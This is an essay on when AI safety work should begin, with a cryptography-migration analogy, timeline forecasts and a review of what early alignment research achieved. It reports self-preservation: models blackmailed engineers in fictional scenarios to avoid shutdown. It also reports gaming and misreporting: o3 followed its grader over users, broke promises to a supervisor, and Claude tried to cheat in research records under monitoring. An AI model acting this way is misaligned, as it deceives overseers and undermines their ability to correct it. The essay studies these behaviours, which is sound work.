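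Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards on 30 November 2026. Both standards depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and use lattices with extra structure to keep the keys small. The attack exploits that structure and requires a quantum computer. It is far faster than earlier methods for very large lattices, but much slower for the sizes in the standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers estimate that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest versions.

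The group expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the older algorithms with far fewer resources. Delaying because the new algorithms might fail would mean relying on old ones that are certain to fail once such a computer exists.

### Systems that allow a change of algorithm

Engineers can guard against a flawed algorithm by combining two in a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both to recover the key. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE in a browser experiment in 2019, they combined it with an elliptic curve method, so the 2022 attack on SIKE alone could not expose the traffic. Pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve protects against an attack on ML-KEM by an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer that could break ML-KEM could probably break the curve too. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids whose parts depend on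 different mathematics, and wants NIST to standardise a wider range of algorithms even if some are less efficient.

Engineers can also build systems so that owners can replace an algorithm without replacing everything around it, a property called cryptographic agility. This requires an inventory of where each algorithm is used, software that does not assume a particular key size, and a tested way to install a substitute. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and cryptographic agility makes the choice of algorithm one of them. It reduces the risk of migrating early, since an organisation that chooses the wrong algorithm in 2027 can change it in 2030 at a modest cost. Much of the work is useful whichever algorithm fails.

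Agility cannot protect data that an attacker copied while a flawed algorithm was in use, so long-lived secrets need a hybrid from the start. Supporting several algorithms can also create a weakness. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many web servers use weak keys, which the servers still accepted because of old American export rules. System owners therefore have to remove obsolete algorithms as well as add new ones.

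Some equipment cannot change its algorithm. The NSA warned in December that protections built into a device may stay for its whole working life, so a poor choice at purchase can mean an expensive replacement. When the industry abandoned SHA-1, an older algorithm used in signatures, shop payment terminals were among the last systems to change. A terminal installed next year with a fixed post-quantum algorithm would be safer than one with RSA, but its owner would still have to replace it if cryptographers broke the new algorithm.

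## When work on AI safety should start

When NIST asked cryptographers in 2016 to propose replacements for RSA, the cryptographers already knew how a quantum computer could break it, because Shor had described the method in 1994. People who wanted to make advanced AI safe in the 2010s did not know what kind of system they were preparing for or when anyone would build it, and many AI researchers thought safety work should wait until they knew.

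### The Mars objection

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the objection that work on AI safety is premature in 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might live there in a few hundred years, but nobody had set foot there yet, so he could not see how to worry about it productively. Ng was claiming both that the danger was far off and that early work on it would be useless.

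Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. He also rejected Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody was about to move billions of people to Mars, he argued, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink and eat there.

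Russell's reply is more convincing on why a distant risk can matter now than on whether early work is useful. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and size, so engineers would know what they had to deflect. But in 2015 nobody knew whether human-level AI would come from neural networks, hand-written rules or a simulated brain, and a safety method designed for one might be useless for the others.

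### Szilárd and Asilomar

Supporters of early work looked for cases where people had acted years ahead on a danger from a new technology. In 2015 Katja Grace examined two popular examples for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had reason to hope for encouraging answers because it worked on AI safety.

One report was about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who realised in September 1933 that neutrons might set off a nuclear chain reaction. A day earlier, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilárd secretly patented the idea in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. Grace concluded that several of his important predictions were correct, including that a chain reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

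His actions were less successful. Grace could not establish whether Szilárd meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. Szilárd later persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, which led several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace thought the secrecy had probably slowed Germany's project somewhat, though Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilárd and Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of American work.

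The other report covered the 1975 conference at Asilomar, where biologists agreed on rules for the DNA experiments they had halted. Grace found that the dangers they feared were fairly immediate, which makes the conference a poor example of planning for a distant risk. The dangers also turned out to be almost nonexistent, and experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known that. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general. It may also have prevented legislation, which was a benefit only if the research was better left unregulated.

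Neither case is an example of early action averting a distant danger. Szilárd foresaw a dangerous technology a decade ahead, but he could reason from a specific physical mechanism, which people worrying about AI in 2015 lacked.

### Which work to do early

Ord argued in the July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some kinds of work lose most of their value if done too early, and others if done too late. Ng and Russell, by contrast, both discussed early work as if it were all of one kind.

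The reason to wait is that people are nearsighted about distant risks. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that AI was not the largest risk, or that a different part of the problem mattered more. Ordinary AI researchers might have done the work anyway, or policy work might have been a better use of the time. Later researchers can avoid some of these mistakes and may also have better tools.

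Ord gave four reasons to start early. One is course setting, which means working out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and, if so, redirecting it. The sooner people correct such a mistake, the less effort they waste. Another is self-improvement, which includes education, political influence and better-run organisations. For example, someone who takes a degree at 22 has more years to use it than someone who takes it at 45.

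Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour much faster, and Ord thought one early hour spent on it could produce a hundred later hours. Recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that expands too quickly may lose its original values or collapse.

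The last reason to start early is serial depth. Some work has to happen in stages, each finished before the next can start. If a safety problem required ten successive discoveries and each took two years, the work would take 20 years, however many people joined near the end. Ord was least certain about this reason. Examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years, and he did not know how the benefit compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

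He concluded that for the next decade people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, and that an hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to later research, an early hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth a hundred times as much as an early hour of specific research.

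These guesses are not based on data. Ord also made a large exception for early research that helps people find out whether a risk is credible, or that attracts academics, donors and recruits. A new field can hardly win academic respect without publishing results, so his advice is more useful for choosing which early research to do than for deciding whether to do any.

### Two models of early and late AI

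Ord's argument works best if people know roughly when AI will arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered what changes if they do not. Many people will have time to work on safety if AI comes late, but only those already aware of the problem can help if it comes early. He therefore compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at it arriving "later" (in 20 to 70 years).

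The models start from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose, for example, that solving it could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. With x researcher-years of total effort, the chance is:

chance of success = ln(x / 10) / ln(10,000)

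The benefit of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve:

1 / (x × ln(10,000)) ≈ 0.11 / x

An extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points if the problem will receive 100 researcher-years in total, but only a tenth of that if it will receive 1,000. The value of an extra unit of work is therefore inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will receive.

Two other things affect the value of the extra unit. The problem has to arise, which has probability p, and today's work has to be relevant when it does, which Cotton-Barratt measures with a nearsightedness factor, n. If r is the total effort, the extra unit is worth p × n / r, up to a constant. The comparison between the two kinds of work is:

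value of soon work / value of later work = (p soon / p later) × (n soon / n later) × (r later / r soon)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last row of the table is for the second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Median | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| p soon / p later | Chance that AI comes within 20 years, against the 50 years after that | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
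| n soon / n later | How relevant today's work will be in each case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r later / r soon | Total work on each problem by the time AI arrives | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h later / h soon | Work on each problem up to 2015 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first ratio counts against work on early AI. A ratio of 0.22 means that if AI arrives within 70 years, there is about an 18% chance that it comes in the first 20. The second ratio favours early AI slightly, because people can see a nearer problem more clearly. The third favours it heavily, because a problem that arises later will receive far more work. Together they give:

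0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of safety work aimed at AI that arrives early was worth about three times as much as one aimed at AI that arrives later, even though early arrival was much less likely.

This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do. The second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work on each problem keeps growing in proportion to what people have already done. If past work is h and it grows G-fold before AI arrives, the final total is h × G. An extra unit today also grows G-fold, so it raises the final total by a fraction 1 / h, whatever G is. Since the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, the benefit is proportional to 1 / h and does not depend on when AI arrives. The estimates then give:

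0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, work aimed at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. Work on early AI still has an advantage because people had done less of it in the past, but that advantage is smaller than the one from total work in the first model.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. His firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, so a good opportunity in either could beat an average one in the other. He concluded more tentatively that people should give more attention to early AI.

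The inputs are much less reliable than the formulas. Eight people estimated the first ratio after a discussion, but only five estimated each of the others, with no discussion. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The same calculations for the second model give 0.17 and 17. One person is unlikely to hold all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

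The result also depends on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort. If it rose with the square root instead, an extra unit of effort would be worth 1 / √x, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2, and the first model would give about 1. The two kinds of work would then be about equally valuable.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect early scenarios partly because they dislike looking foolish. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for AI that does not come will probably seem to have wasted that time, even if preparing was the right decision. Managers overspent on Y2K, which had a known date, because they feared blame. When the date is unknown, the same fear can discourage people from preparing at all.

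### How the forecasts have held up

Both essays relied on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability or effect. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median estimate gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 if only leading researchers were counted. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean by 2035. None of these dates has passed, so nobody can yet judge whether the forecasts were right, but forecasters have since moved their estimates much earlier.

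In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord describes how AI timelines have shortened. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the average predicted time until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% in that year. Ord also cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, people called timelines of 10 to 20 years short. Many people who now defend "long" timelines mean the same range, so most of Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period would count as late today.

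The estimates have not moved steadily in one direction. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) nevertheless reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

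Then, in November, they brought their forecast for AI that can replace human AI researchers forward to 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluators had unusually deep access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

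Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their model's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year.

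Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation of the public data. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained from the same method a year later. If so, its progress should continue at the new rate, but we would have less reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

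Even without that objection, faster research need not lead straight to superintelligence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep speeding up. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to cause a larger improvement, even with the same number of chips.

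Other measures of capability also need careful reading. By July 2026, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, according to Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. But METR's human testers had never seen the code, and someone who knew it well might have finished much faster. The figures also refer to tasks that a model completes half the time. As a rule of thumb, models always succeed at about a third of such tasks, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest, which is not reliable enough for a company to dismiss its staff. Programming is also only one part of AI research, and it is unusually easy to train models on because a computer can check whether a program works.

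If the AI Futures Project is right, Ord's 2014 schedule allowed too little time for research. A decade spent mainly on growth and course setting would have ended in 2024, leaving about three years for specialist work before AI could take over the research. If AI reaches that point in 2038 instead, specialists would have 14 years.

Cotton-Barratt's median estimate for early arrival also looks low. The second model favours work on early AI once the first ratio exceeds one third, which corresponds to a 25% chance of arrival within the first 20 years. In March 2026 Ord put the chance of transformative AI at about 20% within five years and 50% by 2038, which implies more than 25% by 2035. With that probability and the other median estimates, both models would have favoured work on early AI. The highest estimate given in 2015, equivalent to a 63% chance, was closer to what the AI Futures Project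 now expects.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord responds to these shifting forecasts by planning for many dates at once. *Broad Timelines* is about transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years (before 2029) and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100 years (after about 2126).

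He thinks everyone should have a similarly wide range, because well-informed people disagree and many are very uncertain themselves. Even Kokotajlo, who was known for expecting AI early, had a wide range in March. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task, but his median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. His forecast implied a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

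Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister who hears that experts find many dates credible may pick the most convenient one. Or the minister may wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until AI is about to transform the world, when only crude responses would be possible. Any trigger that gives less warning than the required lead time has the same weakness.

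He recommends a portfolio of short and long projects. Governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world will be least ready. But people who already work on AI safety may be focusing too much on early arrival and neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department.

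Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when people's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, they should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

Ord's evidence that long projects can succeed comes partly from experience. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. These are good examples of what growth can achieve, but they are successes Ord knows well, and he does not estimate how many similar efforts failed.

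Late arrival also changes which projects are worth starting. By 2035 the leading companies, the technology and the American government may all be different. Ord therefore advises people planning for late arrival to avoid work that depends on the details of today's models, and not to give up their principles to please whoever is in charge now.

In July 2026 Ord kept his median estimate for AI's arrival at 2038, although he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He said a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value because AI could arrive first, and still be worthwhile if its effect would otherwise be 10 or 100 times that of the alternatives. He added that individuals do not each have to hedge, as long as someone is preparing for every plausible period. He thought governments' neglect of early arrival was a bigger mistake than his colleagues' overconfidence about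 it.

One of Ord's reasons for expecting a later date is that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate with no work experience. To learn to run a large company, it could need years of seeing how its decisions turn out. Ord put this delay at anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The delay gives people more time before AI transforms the economy, but not necessarily before AI automates AI research, which could happen entirely within the laboratory.

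### Replies from people who expect AI sooner

Some researchers accept Ord's wide range but still think most people should concentrate on early arrival. One who replied to the essay gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The researcher argued that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce, and that people can plan for it more precisely because less will have changed by then. The researcher added that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at late arrival seldom helps much if AI comes early.

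Suppose a five-year project would produce k times the value of a quick one if it were finished before AI arrives, and P is the chance that AI arrives first. The long project is better if k × (1 − P) is greater than 1. With Ord's P of 20%, k has to exceed only 1.25, but it has to exceed 2 if P is 50% and 10 if P is 90%. If the quick project is three times as valuable because so few people are preparing for early arrival, these thresholds rise to 3.75, 6 and 30. A new research field might exceed the first two, but very few projects could be expected to exceed the last.

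The claim that early work remains useful is plausible for methods of testing models, which later researchers can adapt, but less convincing for political choices. Another participant in the discussion objected that AI companies use the prospect of AI arriving early to justify building more powerful systems themselves, arguing that a careful company should lead. If AI would otherwise have come late, building these systems makes the situation worse by bringing it forward.

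Others think Ord is wrong that safety researchers are already well prepared for early arrival, because much of their research could not finish in time. If a problem needs several discoveries in sequence, hiring more people cannot make ten years of work take one year. Slowing AI development would then do more good than adding researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, came to a similar view in November 2026. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

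Mowshowitz expects AI sooner than Ord does, but puts the chance that it can replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without the crucial events. His position is close to Ord's case for a portfolio, but with more of the effort going into the next year or two.

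## What early AI safety work produced

Ord guessed in 2014 that doing research on a specific risk then might be worth less than a tenth as much as doing it later. Some researchers did such work anyway, years before anyone had built the language models that now cause most of the concern. Those models provide a partial test of the early work's value.

### Faults named in advance

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and five colleagues described five problems that could lead machine learning systems to cause accidents. They chose problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and expected them to become more important as AI improved. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the five as harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight of work that people cannot fully check, unsafe exploration, and conditions that differ from those in training.

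Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt. It might puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt repeatedly.

Ten years later, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related fault in OpenAI's o3. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, investigated whether the model did what its developers intended or whatever its grader rewarded. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. As long as it rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves identically to one that does what its developers intended.

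To separate them, the researchers took versions of o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, written like news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code (A) and users preferred another (B). In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure was:

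grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

A gap of 100 percentage points means the model always followed the grader, and −100 means it always followed the users. Across 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader more as training went on. When the documents set users against the developer instead of the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

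The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise almost as often before it saw any documents as it did with the ones about task completion, so those documents did not create the dishonesty.

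These versions never reached the public, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. But the measure passed a check in which the researchers applied it to an open model that another group had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues was right about the kind of fault to expect, but its warning did not prevent it. The paper also drew on about 170 existing papers, and anyone who trained models by reward would probably have met the problem before long anyway. The newer form of the fault is hard to remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, explains that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what the grader currently rewards.

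The early list was also incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and focuses on difficulties that such frameworks leave out. However, one proposal from 2016 has lasted. Amodei and colleagues suggested deliberately giving systems opportunities to misbehave, so that developers would notice if a system took them. Companies now test models with similar traps, called honeypots.

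### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to give each clip a score, R, that predicted their choices:

chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

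A second program scored examples of the AI system's behavior to predict which ones people would prefer. If one example scored a point higher than another, the program predicted that people would choose it 73% of the time. The system then trained to earn high scores from this program. About 900 human comparisons, less than an hour's work for one person, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method also led to reward hacking, in which a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it.

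The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), transferred well from simulated robots to language. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same approach later that year, and RLHF became a standard part of training chat models. The method was useful years later because it did not depend on what kind of system people were judging.

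Critics of RLHF mainly argue that it made chat models good enough to sell and so sped up the race to build more powerful AI. One critic estimated that ChatGPT alone advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI all involved people evaluating its behaviour, so somebody had to find out how well that worked. He had expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to respond. He thought RLHF had made little difference to companies' revenue so far, since training on examples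 of good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable.

That last argument reduces the credit the 2017 work deserves as well as the blame. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and might well have developed something similar. If so, the 2017 work did little to speed up AI, but also little to make chat models safer than they would otherwise have been. Christiano claims only that research on RLHF can be beneficial when it addresses a real alignment problem.

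### Mathematics for idealised agents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more abstract work. They did not know how engineers would build advanced AI, so they studied idealised agents that always choose the action that best serves their goals.

In 2015, researchers tried to design an agent that would let people switch it off. An agent that is rewarded only for finishing its task has a reason to stop people from pressing the off button. If the designers also reward it for shutting down, it may have a reason to get the button pressed. They can balance the two rewards so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the button, but then it also has no reason to keep the button working. The researchers found no complete solution.

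The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's best-known result, logical induction (2016), concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi should give each possible value a probability of about one in ten, even though the digit is fixed. The institute found a procedure for setting such probabilities and improving them over time. It guarantees that nobody using an efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits against those probabilities while risking only a limited sum. The procedure is far too slow for practical use.

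Neither result showed engineers how to train a language model, but the worry about off buttons proved relevant. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one example, the model reasoned almost exactly as the idealised agent does, concluding that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not otherwise pursue its main goal.

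The cause may have been different, though. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had too little safety training for situations where it used software tools, and fell back on patterns from its earlier training on human writing, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. The theorists predicted the behaviour, but their mathematics did not lead to the fix.

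The institute lost confidence in its research. In December 2020 it reported that a newer, mostly unpublished programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. The 2024 judgement covered the whole field as well as the institute's own mathematics, so it does not prove that the theory was worthless.

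### People and institutions

The growth of the field is easier to measure than what its work produced. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number in technical research rose from 300 to 600, or about 26% a year, and the number in policy and other work rose from 100 to 500. These are rough counts of staff at known organisations and depend on how safety work is defined.

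Some of the early researchers now do the work they had argued for. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 one, contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). The centre's evaluation team became an independent organisation, METR, in 2023. METR has since carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and advises the European AI Office.

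An organisation like METR takes years to build a staff and earn companies' trust, so it could hardly have been created in 2026, when it was needed. Its access still depends on the companies. For its November report on Anthropic, METR could disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, but it could not overrule them.

The same network of people also helped build AI. Amodei, who worked on both the 2016 and 2017 papers, now runs Anthropic, and Schulman co-wrote the 2016 paper. In arguing for growth, Ord counts the labour that recruits add to safety, but some recruits went on to make AI more capable.

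### How far current training reaches

Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour. They used older Claude models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the training data could not have included them. The table gives the main results for Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypot tests. Tokens are the word fragments that models process.

| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
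|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In those examples a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training is quite unlike the tests. The model also did better in a broader automated audit than models trained on the traps. Most of the improvement depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

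Training directly on the traps can give misleadingly good results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. Developers therefore cannot tell from the final examples alone what a model will learn from them.

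Training may also only partly shape a model's character. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on documents about the constitution, models described their own beliefs differently from Claude's. The low rates in the table come from a limited range of tests, which cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. The researchers do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking when the training itself encourages it, as happened with o3.

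Nobody could have done these experiments in 2016, because they require models that can explain an ethical choice in prose. They support Ord's point about nearsightedness, because some of the most useful research could not be done until such systems existed.

### Leaving the research to AI systems

Some people would take that point further and leave most alignment research to AI, much as some owners hope that AI will repair their date faults cheaply. They argue mainly that labour will soon be far more plentiful. If AI systems could do the equivalent of 100,000 years of human research before the danger arrives, then on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, one more researcher-year today would add about 0.0001 percentage points to the chance of success. If the total were only 100 researcher-years, it would add about a thousand times as much.

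METR's measurements make this seem less remote than it did a few years ago. Kinniment and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that it is up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. If that growth rate continued for a year, the figure would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

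Better models also help human researchers work faster. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two randomly assigned Claude models to try to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight.

But all of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America, and alignment research involves many judgements of that kind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that extrapolating from METR's data overstates the length of tasks that models complete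 80% of the time by factors of 33 and 41, compared with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. Based on evidence from September, METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

AI can already do some alignment research. Anthropic had Claude search the literature, propose training methods and test them on ten faults, including deception and flattery. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap between a small model's score and a perfect one. Methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average, although Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison was uneven, because Claude could make more than 150 attempts while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

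In a harder trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could work this quickly because people had already built benchmarks to score each attempt. Early research on measurement may therefore become more valuable as AI labour becomes cheaper, while research that AI could easily repeat may become less valuable.

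The first objection to leaving the work to AI is that someone has to check the results. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the time in a research project and only people can do it. If AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / s)

If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast, and even if AI does its part a thousand times as fast, the project goes only 9.9 times as fast. Developers could let AI do the checking too, but the checker might share the researcher's faults. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in about 1,600 records of Claude's research and found attempts in 39. The company thinks the search caught most attempts because this model's cheating tends to appear in its written reasoning, which may not be true of later models. A model that had learned to please its grader might produce alignment research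 that convinces reviewers without being right.

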